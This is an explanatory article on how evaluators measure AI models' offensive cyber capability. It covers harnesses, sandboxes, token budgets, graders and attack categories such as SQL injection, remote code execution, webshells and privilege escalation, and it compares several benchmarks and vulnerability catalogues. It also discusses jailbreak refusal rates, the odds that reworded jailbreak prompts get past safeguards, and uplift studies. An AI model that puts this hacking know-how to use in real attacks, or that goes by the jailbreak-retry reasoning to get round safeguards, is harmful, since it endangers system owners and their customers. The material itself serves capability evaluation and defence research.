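# Attack categories used to measure the offensive cyber capability of AI models

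## How an AI model is tested at breaking into computer systems

Offensive cyber evaluations test whether an AI model can break into computer systems. Typically, the evaluator sets up software with a known security flaw on an isolated machine, connects the model to it, sets a goal such as reading a protected database or running commands on the server, and checks whether the model achieves that goal. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model. So do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, university groups, and specialist firms such as Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments.

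Evaluators group the results they ask a model to achieve into attack categories, such as privilege escalation (gaining more rights than an account should have) or SQL injection (getting outside input to run as a database query). A percentage score in any category means little without knowing how the evaluator set up the test, because several set-up choices can change the score substantially.

### From a flaw to a breach

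A small online shop, for example, has a web server that receives visitors' requests and sends back pages. A database behind the server holds customers and orders, and the server's disk holds product photos, settings and the shop's code. Customers have accounts that show them their own orders, while an administrator has an account that can change anything.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. Suppose the shop's programmers forgot to make the server check who is asking before it changes an account's rights. That mistake can exist for years without harming anyone. An exploit is the input or code that uses the vulnerability to cause a breach, in this case a request that makes the server promote an ordinary customer to administrator. The security outcome is what the attacker gains, in this case control of prices,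 orders and customer records.

An attacker can reach the same outcome through different flaws, or use one flaw to reach several outcomes. A flaw in the shop's search box might expose the same customer records through the database, without an administrator account. An administrator who can upload files may be able to upload one that gives control of the whole server. So an evaluator has to specify exactly which outcome counts as success.

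A model can also complete only part of an attack. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, an overview of published tests, describes four successive steps: finding the vulnerability, triggering it, exploiting it to run unauthorised code, and doing what an attacker wants, such as taking data. A test that records only the last step gives a zero both to a model that found the vulnerability but failed to exploit it and to a model that found nothing.

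### The parts of a test

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a computer system, it has to work as an agent, which means it is connected to tools, such as a command line and a file editor, and run in a loop so that it can act, see the result and try again. The software that runs the loop is called the harness, or scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a better harness around the same model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

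The target runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the attack away from other systems. Most evaluators build it from containers, which package a program with everything it needs and separate it from the rest of the machine. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) did this in *CVE-Bench* for 40 published vulnerabilities in real web applications, typically with the application in one container and its database in another. They also wrote a working exploit for each vulnerability to prove that the task could be solved. Set-up and exploit together took 5 to 24 hours of work per vulnerability. This check is worthwhile because, as Anthropic warns, when a strong model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task itself is usually broken. Some sandboxes are more closed than others. The AI Security Institute, for example, has deliberately allowed internet access in its cyber tests.

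Starting access is the access an agent has when a test begins. In *CVE-Bench*, the agent gets the application's address and, for the privilege escalation objective, an ordinary user's login. In the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines, the attacker starts already inside the network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error in the institute's hardest range gave the model a head start.

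The attack objective is the security outcome that the evaluator asks the model to achieve. Zhu and colleagues listed eight objectives, including reading the database, creating a file on the server and logging in as administrator, and counted achieving any one of them as success. They prohibited guessing passwords by brute force and attacking the scoring system.

Each attempt also has a budget, which limits the actions, time, money or tokens (the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes) it may use. For years the limit hardly mattered, because models got stuck early and more time didn't help. That changed around November 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports experiments run with Irregular. Newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and they solved about 8%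 of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In the institute's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. By that standard, the 30 rounds of action that Zhu and colleagues allowed per attempt seem restrictive, and low scores from tests of that period probably understate what longer runs would have achieved.

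The last component is the grader, the program or person that decides whether the agent reached the objective. A good grader ignores what the agent reports and inspects the system. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent announces that it has booked a flight, and the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The *CVE-Bench* grader runs beside the web application and checks, for instance, whether the site still responds, whether the database has changed and when the administrator last logged in. Grading the outcome leaves the agent free to choose its method, which suits a task with many possible solutions. However, the grader misses any attack that its checks don't cover, a limitation that *CVE-Bench* acknowledges.

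### Why evaluators moved from puzzles to working software

The cheapest way to test a model's knowledge of hacking is a quiz, and models do well on these. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports accuracy above 85% on general security knowledge for one of the company's lighter models. Such a score shows that the model knows the material, but not that it can carry out an attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cautions that question-and-answer tests alone may not reflect the competence of a serious attacker. Amazon also gave the model practical challenges and had human experts probe it.

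Those practical challenges were mostly capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), a format borrowed from human hacking competitions. The organiser hides a secret string, the flag, in deliberately vulnerable software, and the contestant finds it and submits it as proof of success. This makes grading easy, and human results are available for comparison. Cybench, a widely used set of 40 such tasks, came from four competitions, where the fastest human team took from 2 minutes to 25 hours depending on the task. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that when Cybench was first run, the best model working without hints solved 17.5% of the tasks, and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

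That headroom has mostly gone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the institute's own expert-level CTFs before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that by late 2025 his firm regarded the public benchmarks as "totally saturated". Slater has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells AI-driven attack testing, but the institute's figures are consistent with it.

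Harder puzzles could in principle fix saturation, but not the other complaint about CTFs, which is that the format leaves out parts of a real attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which tested a model on 50 CTFs supplied by Irregular, notes that none of them requires keeping access to a system after breaking in, finding new vulnerabilities at scale or working against hardened targets. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, adds the structure of a real intrusion, in which the attacker has to discover which services are exposed, gain a foothold, gather information and spread from machine to machine.

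There is some direct evidence that puzzle-solving transfers badly to real systems. Zhu and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-4o, in three harnesses. The one designed for CTFs did clearly worse than the other two on real web applications. The researchers attributed this to differences in exploration, since a CTF gives a clear target, whereas a working application has many pages and functions, most of them without vulnerabilities. The result supports testing on real applications, though it comes from one 2024 model, and newer ones may explore better in any harness.

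Newer tests therefore tend to use real software with known vulnerabilities, or whole simulated networks, and require a concrete outcome. Axios reports that a benchmark Irregular released in June 2026 measures whether a model can run code remotely, escalate privileges and reach a restricted network. Some of these tests still use a flag, as CTFs do, to measure success against a realistic target. They hide it where only an attacker who has run unauthorised code can read it.

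### Zero-day and one-day conditions

The task depends on how much the evaluator tells the model about the vulnerability. In the zero-day condition, the model is told nothing and has to find a way in on its own. In the one-day condition, it gets a description of a vulnerability that has already been published. The names come from real-world security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no fix exists. Once they publish the flaw, usually with a fix, attackers can read about it and use it against anyone who has not installed the update.

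Zero-day tests normally use a published flaw and withhold its details from the model, rather than using a true zero-day. A model trained after publication may have read about the flaw anyway. One-day tests vary in how much information they give the model. Zhu and colleagues supplied only the short description from the US government's public vulnerability database, while other evaluators add the fix itself, which shows where the flaw was. One-day scores from different tests may therefore reflect tasks of quite different difficulty.

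In *CVE-Bench*, the description of the flaw mostly helped, but one of the three harnesses scored higher over five attempts without it. Without the description, the agent sometimes found an easier flaw in the same application than the one described. The grader counted this as a success, and the choice of flaw would matter little to a real shop owner whose site was broken into.

### One attempt or several

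Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators repeat each task. They can then report how often a single attempt succeeds (pass@1) or how many tasks the model solves at least once in several attempts (pass@5 for five attempts). A stricter measure counts only tasks that the model solves every time.

Two imaginary models attempt the same ten tasks. Model A always solves five of them and never solves the others. Model B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

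| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in five | 50% | 97% |
| Success on all five | 50% | 3% |

The two models score the same when they get one attempt at each target. With five attempts, Model B can break into nearly every target, because its chance of failing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

The figure for repeated attempts is the better guide when an attacker can retry unnoticed, because one success is enough. The one-attempt figure is more useful when the target has an alert security team, which may stop the attacker after the first clumsy attempt. As of April 2026, the AI Security Institute's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, conditions that favour repeated attempts.

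Success rates estimated from a few runs are also imprecise. Mythos Preview completed one of those ranges in 3 of 10 attempts, which shows that it can be done, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Irregular has proposed reporting cost per success instead, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost is $50 per break-in, which one can compare with what the break-in would be worth to a criminal.

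### Capability, willingness and added help

Even a well-run test with a generous budget measures only how a model performs under that test's set-up, and people often read the score as a measure of something else.

Capability is what a model can do with its safeguards off. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop a released model from helping with attacks. Evaluators disable the safeguards they can, in the AI Security Institute's words "to best assess the maximum capability of models", because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. For example, the Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved its hardest range in every completed run, and states that the result does not reflect performance with safeguards engaged.

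Willingness is what the released model will do when asked. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the safeguards), up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with this improvement, repeated attempts raise the chance of getting through. If each rewording of a request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of five rewordings would succeed about 36% of the time. The true figure could be well below or above that, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies tighter limits to risky ones. For models whose weights anyone can download, capability is the number to look at, because users can easily strip out the refusal training, as the AI Security Institute notes, which leaves almost no difference between what the model can do and what it will do.

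Researchers use "uplift" to mean the help a model gives a particular attacker beyond the tools and skills they already have. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats uplift as a risk separate from autonomous attack, but measures it with CTFs. That seems a weak proxy, because a model solving a puzzle alone shows what help it could offer but not how much of that help a person could use. A trial with people measures uplift more directly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to leading 2025 chatbots and compared the two groups on three chains of attack tasks. The differences in how many participants completed a whole chain were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, completion rates were 18 percentage points higher with access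 for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI. Half of the participants with access ran into refusals, so the trial measured uplift from models with their safeguards on.

The earlier trial's null result is a poor guide to what a novice could do now. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available to the public in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that needed no security knowledge. Unlike the earlier trial, this test had no control group. Both the models and the way of using them had also changed, and how much each change contributed is unknown.

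How much an attacker gains from an AI model depends on who they are. Unskilled attackers used to need malicious code written by someone more skilled, and an agent that writes it on demand removes that need. A criminal group with its own exploit developers presumably gains mostly speed. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests of offence alone don't measure this benefit.

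## What each attack category means and what it gives an attacker

An attacker's gain also depends on which security outcome the model can achieve. Reading one file from a web server and taking over the whole machine both count as successful break-ins, but reading the file may do the owner no harm.

Three published lists cover most of the outcomes that evaluators ask for. *CVE-Bench* has eight objectives, which Zhu and colleagues call "standard attacks". *AutoEG*, a 2026 paper by Yang, Cheng and colleagues on generating exploits automatically, defines 29 attack objectives in seven categories for 104 known web vulnerabilities. *FrontierCyber*, Irregular's June 2026 benchmark, sets objectives on phones and databases as well as web services. The lists overlap a good deal, but they sometimes use the same word for different things.

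### SQL injection

Most web applications keep their data in a database and fetch it with queries in a language called SQL. When a customer types "blue kettle" into the shop's search box, the application puts those words into a query for matching products. If the programmers didn't keep the customer's words separate from the query itself, the application has a flaw called SQL injection, which lets a visitor type text that the database runs as an instruction.

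Attackers mainly use SQL injection to steal data. They can read whatever the website's database account can read, which in a small shop is probably everything. If that account can also write, they can change prices or delete orders. Some databases can also run commands on the machine that hosts them, and Yang and colleagues include this in their definition of the category. Attackers can also use SQL injection to get into a network. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), a page in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several hacking groups that gained their first access this way, including APT39 and Axiom.

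Tests accept different things as proof. Yang and colleagues have three objectives in this category: an error message from the database, its version number, or information about its tables. An error message shows that the flaw exists, but an attacker who has only that has stolen nothing. Zhu and colleagues require the contents of a particular table, which is much closer to theft. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, tightened the check for one kind of SQL injection, so the agent must now extract real data there too.

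Attackers have long had programs that automate SQL injection, and MITRE lists two of them. A model that succeeds only where such a program would also succeed gives an attacker little new. A category score doesn't separate these successes from the more interesting ones, where the program fails.

### Reading sensitive information

This category covers reading anything on the server that outsiders shouldn't see, often through a flaw that lets a visitor choose which file the server sends back. It accounts for 24 of the 104 vulnerabilities in *AutoEG*.

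The harm from reading a file depends on what the file contains. One objective asks for the server's list of user accounts, which contains no passwords on modern Linux systems and is conventionally used as harmless proof that an attack worked. Others ask for the database username and password or the administrator credentials of a storage service. With these credentials, an attacker can log in like a legitimate user and may get into other machines where someone reused the password. Another objective requires only that the agent open the administrator's page. Yang and colleagues weight all of these equally, so a high score in this category could mean anything from a nuisance to the loss of the whole database.

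Zhu and colleagues ask the agent to retrieve as many files as it can and send back their names and contents, which the grader checks. They score file access separately from database access.

A thief who can read a shop's customer records can sell them, or threaten to publish them unless the shop pays, without running a program on the shop's server.

### Arbitrary file write

Arbitrary file write lets an attacker add or change files on a server without permission. On an online shop's server, the attacker could vandalize a product photo. More seriously, they might change a settings file to turn off a password check, or change a program file so that it sends them every customer's card number. Yang and colleagues mention data corruption, lasting access and further exploitation as possible results.

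Evaluators check for this ability by asking the agent to create a harmless file. Yang and colleagues, for example, ask for a new file containing a short fixed string, or for a new folder. In the original *CVE-Bench*, the agent had to create a file with a set name in a place that the application's users should not be able to reach.

Most of these proof files go into the server's temporary folder, which any program can write to on a typical Linux system. Success therefore shows that the attacker can write somewhere on the disk, but not that they can write to arbitrary locations. They may not be able to overwrite the shop's own code, for example, which a careful administrator would have made read-only for the web server. Scores in this category probably overstate how often a model could do serious damage with a file alone.

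### Remote command execution

Remote command execution is the ability to run commands on someone else's machine over a network. As proof, Yang and colleagues typically ask for the name of the user account that the web server's software runs under, which an outsider normally has no way to query. *AgentCyberRange* requires the agent to make the server run a program that the evaluators specify.

The ability to run commands has the widest consequences of any category, because an attacker who has it can usually do most of the other things on the list. They can read and change files, install software and use the machine's processing power. MITRE records one campaign, ShadowRay, in which intruders exploited exposed servers to steal computing power and data.

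Command execution is also the most likely of these categories to lead to ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. MITRE's page lists the ransomware groups BlackByte, Medusa, Play and INC Ransom among those that enter through vulnerable public-facing systems. But one web server is seldom worth a large ransom, so the attacker has to take further steps to reach the machines a company depends on.

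How far the attacker gets also depends on the defender. The attacker's commands run with the rights of the exploited program, so MITRE advises giving such programs as few rights as possible. It also advises separating public servers from the rest of the network. If the application runs on a cloud service, an attacker who compromises it may also be able to reach the interfaces that control the customer's cloud account, according to MITRE.

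Zhu and colleagues, like Irregular, write "remote code execution", while Yang and colleagues write "remote command execution". Both terms are abbreviated RCE. Code execution is slightly broader, since an attacker can sometimes make a web application run their code without reaching the operating system's command line. One of the proofs in *AutoEG*, which calls a built-in diagnostic function, is an example. The difference is usually small in web tests.

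### Webshells

A webshell is a file that an attacker leaves on a web server to keep control of the server. The attacker requests the file's address like any other page on the site, and the server runs the commands in the request.

A webshell lets an attacker keep the ability to run commands on a server. The file stays on the disk when the server restarts, and it keeps working after the owner fixes the flaw the attacker used to plant it, unless somebody finds and deletes it. The attacker can come back weeks later or sell the access to someone else, such as a ransomware group.

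Yang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent either uploads a webshell and connects to it or obtains a reverse shell, a connection that the server opens to the attacker's machine and through which it receives commands. A reverse shell need not leave any file behind and normally ends when the connection drops, so an agent can score in this category without gaining lasting access. Only five of the 104 vulnerabilities belong here, so a few results can change the category's scores considerably. Simple automatic checks were enough for most objectives in *AutoEG*, but the researchers had to inspect some results by hand, including webshells.

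*CVE-Bench* has no equivalent category. Irregular lists persistence after a reboot as an objective. This is a cleaner measure of lasting access because it doesn't depend on whether the agent used a webshell or another method.

### Privilege escalation

Privilege escalation means moving from an account or process with few rights to one with more. A web server has at least two sets of accounts, and evaluators differ on which set they mean. An online shop, for example, has accounts for its customers and its administrator, while the machine it runs on has separate accounts, including one (called root on Linux) that can do nearly anything.

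Zhu and colleagues mean the shop's accounts, and their grader checks whether an ordinary user of the website has become an administrator of it. Yang and colleagues define the category as moving from the web application to higher-privileged access to the system, which points to the machine's accounts. Yet only one of their five objectives, adding a new account to the server itself, clearly fits that definition. The others include getting past a login page and obtaining the administrator's password, both of which an agent could do without leaving the web application. The network tests in *AgentCyberRange* match the stricter meaning, because the agent has to prove its access by placing a file in a folder that belongs to root.

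Administrator access to the shop lets an attacker take customer records and redirect payments, and on many sites also install add-ons, which may open a way to run commands. A ransomware group would much rather have root access, which lets an attacker switch off security software, read every other program's data and erase the logs.

Tests also differ in what they count as privilege escalation. Zhu and colleagues treat an unauthorised administrator login as a separate attack, while Yang and colleagues include login bypasses under privilege escalation. The same success could therefore raise a model's privilege escalation score in one test but not in the other.

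*AgentCyberRange* distinguishes "vertical" access control flaws, which give a user an administrator's powers, from "horizontal" ones, which let a customer see another customer's orders. It contains 4 vertical flaws and 13 horizontal ones. A horizontal flaw doesn't raise the attacker's privileges, but if the attacker can go through every customer in turn, the shop may lose as much data as it would through a vertical flaw.

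### Forged requests, redirects and denial of service

Yang and colleagues put the remaining four vulnerabilities in a "miscellaneous" category. The most serious of these is probably server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make the web server send a request to an address it should not contact. The attacker can then often reach machines that are closed to outsiders, such as an internal database or the service that gives cloud programs their credentials. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a standard attack of its own, called "outbound service". They test for it harmlessly by checking whether a request from the web application arrives at a machine that the evaluators control.

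Forged requests can also help an attacker exploit other flaws. MITRE describes a campaign against Ivanti's remote-access products in which intruders first exploited two vulnerabilities, one to bypass a login and one to inject commands. They later used a request forgery flaw to get around the protections against those two vulnerabilities.

Other miscellaneous attacks target the site's visitors. A redirect flaw makes a link to a trusted site lead somewhere else, which mainly helps with phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files). Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in the browser of anyone who visits an affected page, and a test can prove this by making a message pop up on the screen. It accounts for 14 of the 110 web vulnerabilities in *AgentCyberRange*, second only to SQL injection, with 19.

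Denial of service means making a site stop responding to its users. The attacker gains no data or control, but the outage can cost a business a lot of money, and attackers can use it for extortion or sabotage. Zhu and colleagues include it among their eight attack categories. They considered adding file deletion but decided against it because deleting critical files often takes the site down anyway. An agent that crashes the application by accident while trying another attack would presumably be counted as successful, which is a reason to be careful with totals that include this category.

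### The three lists compared

The table matches the categories by outcome. Some of the *FrontierCyber* entries are approximate, because Irregular names its objectives without defining each one.

| What the attacker achieves | *AutoEG* | *CVE-Bench* | *FrontierCyber* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a database | SQL injection | Database access | Information disclosure |
| Reads files or settings | Sensitive information | File access | File access |
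| Changes stored data | – | Database modification | Tampering |
| Writes a file | Arbitrary file write | File creation (dropped in version 2.1.0) | Tampering |
| Runs commands or code | Remote command execution | Remote code execution (from version 2.1.0) | Remote code execution |
| Keeps access | Webshell | – | Persistence after reboots |
| Gains more rights | Privilege escalation | Privilege escalation; administrator login | Privilege escalation |
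| Makes the server send a request | Miscellaneous | Outbound service | – |
| Redirects or attacks visitors | Miscellaneous | – | – |
| Takes the site down | – | Denial of service | – |
| Reaches a closed-off part of the network | – | – | Restricted network segment |
| Reads private data on a phone | – | – | Messages, contacts |

Version 2.0 of *CVE-Bench* kept the original eight attacks. In January 2026, Zhu and colleagues released version 2.1.0. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving hacking agents, explains that this version replaced file creation with remote code execution, which kept the total at eight. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), which adds 20 new tasks in the same format, also counts eight attacks.

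The swap makes the benchmark harder in one respect, because an agent can sometimes create a file through a flaw that gives no control over the server. But not every evaluator uses the new list. Inspect Evals' *CVEBench*, a copy of the benchmark in a collection that the UK AI Security Institute hosts, branched off from an earlier version, and its documentation notes that the original has since changed. OpenAI's February 2026 result for GPT-5.3-Codex used version 1.0, according to *CyberEvolver*. Two *CVE-Bench* scores may therefore come from different lists, and the older list has no separate category for running code.

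The tests also differ in who chooses the objective. In *CVE-Bench*, the agent does. Yang and colleagues and Irregular set the objective in advance, so an agent that was supposed to run commands doesn't get full credit for reading a file instead. *CVE-Bench* better shows whether a model can break in somehow, while tests with a fixed objective are more informative about attackers who want a specific result.

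### Why one break-in counts under several headings

The categories are harder to compare because they describe different kinds of things, and a single break-in can fit several of them. SQL injection is a type of flaw. Arbitrary file write and remote command execution are effects that an attacker can achieve through many types of flaw. A webshell is a means of keeping access, and privilege escalation is a change in the attacker's position.

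Suppose an intruder uses SQL injection to read the shop administrator's password, logs in with it, uploads a webshell, and runs commands through it. This single break-in involves six of the seven *AutoEG* categories.

A single vulnerability can also fit several categories. GCVE's *Unrestricted Upload of File with Dangerous Type*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes an August 2026 record about a product called EFence. Outsiders could upload files to it without logging in, including webshells that let them run code on the server. An evaluator could reasonably classify this flaw as arbitrary file write, webshell or remote command execution.

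Yang and colleagues list a vulnerability under every category in which their experts found an achievable objective. At least 16 of their vulnerabilities appear under both remote command execution and arbitrary file write. Anyone who can run commands can normally create a file, and one of the file-write objectives explicitly requires the agent to run a command and save the result. Some vulnerabilities also appear under both sensitive information and privilege escalation, because getting past a login exposes the pages behind it.

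This makes the category scores less independent than they look. A model that gets better at command execution will probably improve at file write too, without having learned anything about writing files. Flaws that allow many outcomes also count more in the overall score because they produce more tasks. The 104 vulnerabilities yield 660 tasks, or about six each. *AgentCyberRange* instead has the agent report only the code execution when it leads to other effects.

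Sorting by hand produces errors as well. Yang and colleagues list eight vulnerabilities under SQL injection, including a 2013 flaw in how the web server Nginx reads addresses. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say this flaw leads to unauthorised access, remote command execution and webshell upload, with no mention of a database. The entry looks like a mistake, and it makes up an eighth of the category.

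### CWE and MITRE ATT&CK

These lists mix types of flaws with types of attacker behaviour. MITRE maintains a separate public classification for each, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) for flaws and ATT&CK for attacker behaviour.

CWE gives each type of flaw a number. SQL injection is CWE-89, path traversal (which lets a visitor reach files outside the folder they are restricted to) is CWE-22, and server-side request forgery is CWE-918. CWE-434, the type behind the EFence case, covers uploads of dangerous files that the product processes automatically. GCVE links more than 6,400 vulnerabilities to CWE-434.

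Only some attack categories correspond to a single number in this scheme. SQL injection and forged requests each have one. Remote command execution can have many causes, and *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) lists several, including template injection (CWE-1336), unsafe handling of stored objects (CWE-502) and eval injection (CWE-95). A webshell has no number because it is something the attacker supplies rather than a programmer's mistake.

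Unlike the three lists, *CWE-bench* (2026), which measures defence, is built purely on CWE. It covers 185 types of flaw in ten classes, planted in real open-source code. This suits a developer who wants to know which mistakes a model can find. It is much less useful for judging what an attacker would gain, since the same type of flaw can be trivial in one program and disastrous in another. Even lists meant to name flaws tend to mix in effects. The 17 "vulnerability types" in *AgentCyberRange* include SQL injection, which is a flaw, alongside arbitrary file deletion and information disclosure, which are effects.

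ATT&CK groups intruders' methods, called techniques, under tactics, which are the aims those methods serve at each stage of an intrusion. Using a flaw in an internet-facing system is a single technique, Exploit Public-Facing Application, under the tactic Initial Access. MITRE's examples of it include SQL injection, remote command execution and planting a webshell. The last two come from the same AI-assisted intrusion into Mexican government systems. Keeping access and gaining more rights are separate tactics, called Persistence and Privilege Escalation, each with many techniques.

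Much of what the *AutoEG* and *CVE-Bench* lists measure is the attacker's initial entry through a public website, which is only one step of an intrusion. A model could do well in nearly every category and still have shown only that it can take this step. *FrontierCyber* goes beyond this step, with objectives for persistence and for entering a restricted part of the network.

### What the lists leave out

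Many intruders get in without exploiting a software flaw, by logging in with a stolen password or tricking an employee with a convincing message. None of the three lists has a category for either method. Zhu and colleagues give the administrator accounts random passwords to enforce their ban on guessing. That makes sense for a test of exploiting vulnerabilities, but a real shop might well have an administrator whose password is the shop's name. *AgentCyberRange* is more realistic on this point, because 6 of its 110 web vulnerabilities are weak credentials.

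Activity after the first break-in is mostly missing too. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude post-exploitation activity and movement to other machines, which let an attacker spread from one compromised web server through a company's network. The second half of *AgentCyberRange*, set in simulated company networks, gives an idea of how much this leaves out. It covers 12 techniques, including finding passwords on one machine and reusing them on another, searching code repositories, and moving between machines through shared folders.

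Evading detection is the other large gap. Yang and colleagues exclude it, except where it is part of exploiting the flaw itself. Irregular mentions it only as a possible extension, in which the agent would have to reach its objective without setting off alarms. The omission matters less for small organisations, which often have nobody watching the logs.

The lists also all omit the last step of a ransomware attack, encrypting the victim's files. This is one of the technically easier steps, because any program that can read and write files can also encrypt them. Getting enough access to the right machines, including the ones that hold the backups, is harder.

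## How public vulnerability catalogues supply the test cases

To test a model in any of these categories, an evaluator needs software with a real flaw. Public catalogues list tens of thousands of such flaws, usually with the affected versions and links to more information, so many tests on real software start from a catalogue entry. A flaw's catalogue score can therefore determine whether it ends up in a test.

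### The catalogues and who runs them

The main list is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which MITRE maintains under the sponsorship of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Software makers and security researchers submit flaws, and each flaw gets its own number, such as CVE-2024-4223, so that everyone can refer to it the same way. An entry also has a short description and a set of links. Yang and colleagues point out that the descriptions leave out many of the details needed to build a working exploit.

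The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each new CVE entry within about an hour. NIST analysts then enrich the entry by adding a severity score, the type of flaw, a machine-readable list of affected products and further references. *CVE-Bench* took its cases from the NVD.

CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a much shorter list of flaws that attackers have used. US federal civilian agencies have to fix these within two weeks, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The security company VulnCheck keeps a longer list. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy servers in the first half of 2026,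 and that CISA had listed only 12 of them. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in showing that the free list is incomplete. Still, a flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

### The NVD's backlog

The NVD has struggled since February 2024, when the contract for its analysts lapsed and enrichment almost stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and announced that it would clear the backlog, then about 13,000 entries, by the end of September. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General calculated that NIST would have had to process about 6,200 entries a month to do this, and it has never managed more than 5,000. By the end of 2025, the backlog had passed 27,000. The inspectors found no strategic plan for the database. They also found that enrichment took longer than one weekday for 34% of the 226 known exploited flaws they checked,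 although NIST was supposed to handle these first. NIST accepted all six recommendations but suggested that the evaluation was incomplete.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts now prioritize certain groups of entries, including known exploited flaws and critical software, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. Other entries, including nearly all of the old backlog, remain in the database with no date for enrichment. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one. NIST (2026) attributes the changes to the volume of submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

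Evaluators who choose cases by severity score will miss any flaw that has no score yet, however serious it is. Zhu and colleagues used such a filter on entries published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, when the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had few trained analysts to score them. Most submitters supply a score themselves, so few entries may still have lacked one when the researchers searched.

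### How the severity score shapes a test

*CVE-Bench* includes only critical flaws, those that score at least 9.0 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage that would cause.

Suppose the online shop has a flaw that anyone can exploit over the internet, without special conditions, a login or any action by another user. The first part of its score is then:

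Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The four decimals stand for network access, low complexity, no login and no user action. Each would be smaller if the attack were harder in that respect. The second part depends on the damage to confidentiality (C, reading data), integrity (I, changing data) and availability (A, keeping the service running).

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

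Each letter is 0.56 for high damage, 0.22 for low damage and 0 for none. The score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. This version of the formula applies when "scope" is unchanged, meaning the damage stays within the part of the system responsible for the vulnerable software.

| What the attacker can do | Impact | Impact + exploitability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
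| Read data, change data and stop the service | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.873 | 9.760 | 9.8 |
| Read and change data | 6.42 × (1 − 0.44²) = 5.177 | 9.064 | 9.1 |
| Read data only | 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 7.482 | 7.5 |

A flaw that lets any stranger copy the shop's whole customer database, but change nothing, scores 7.5, which is below the cutoff. A changed scope would raise the score only to 8.6, still below the cutoff. A flaw that only crashes the site also scores 7.5.

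The cutoff also excludes many flaws that let a customer become an administrator, because a flaw that requires an ordinary customer's login can't score above 8.8 if scope is unchanged. Cross-site scripting is among the most common flaws, but it usually needs a victim to open a page, and a typical case scores 6.1. According to Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat*, cross-site scripting, SQL injection and unsafe handling of stored objects together made up roughly 10,000 of the 48,196 entries published in 2025.

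*CVE-Bench* still includes reading files and reading the database as objectives, because a flaw that gives an attacker full control also lets them do both. But the agent only encounters these objectives in applications with a more serious flaw, so the benchmark can't show how well a model handles read-only flaws.

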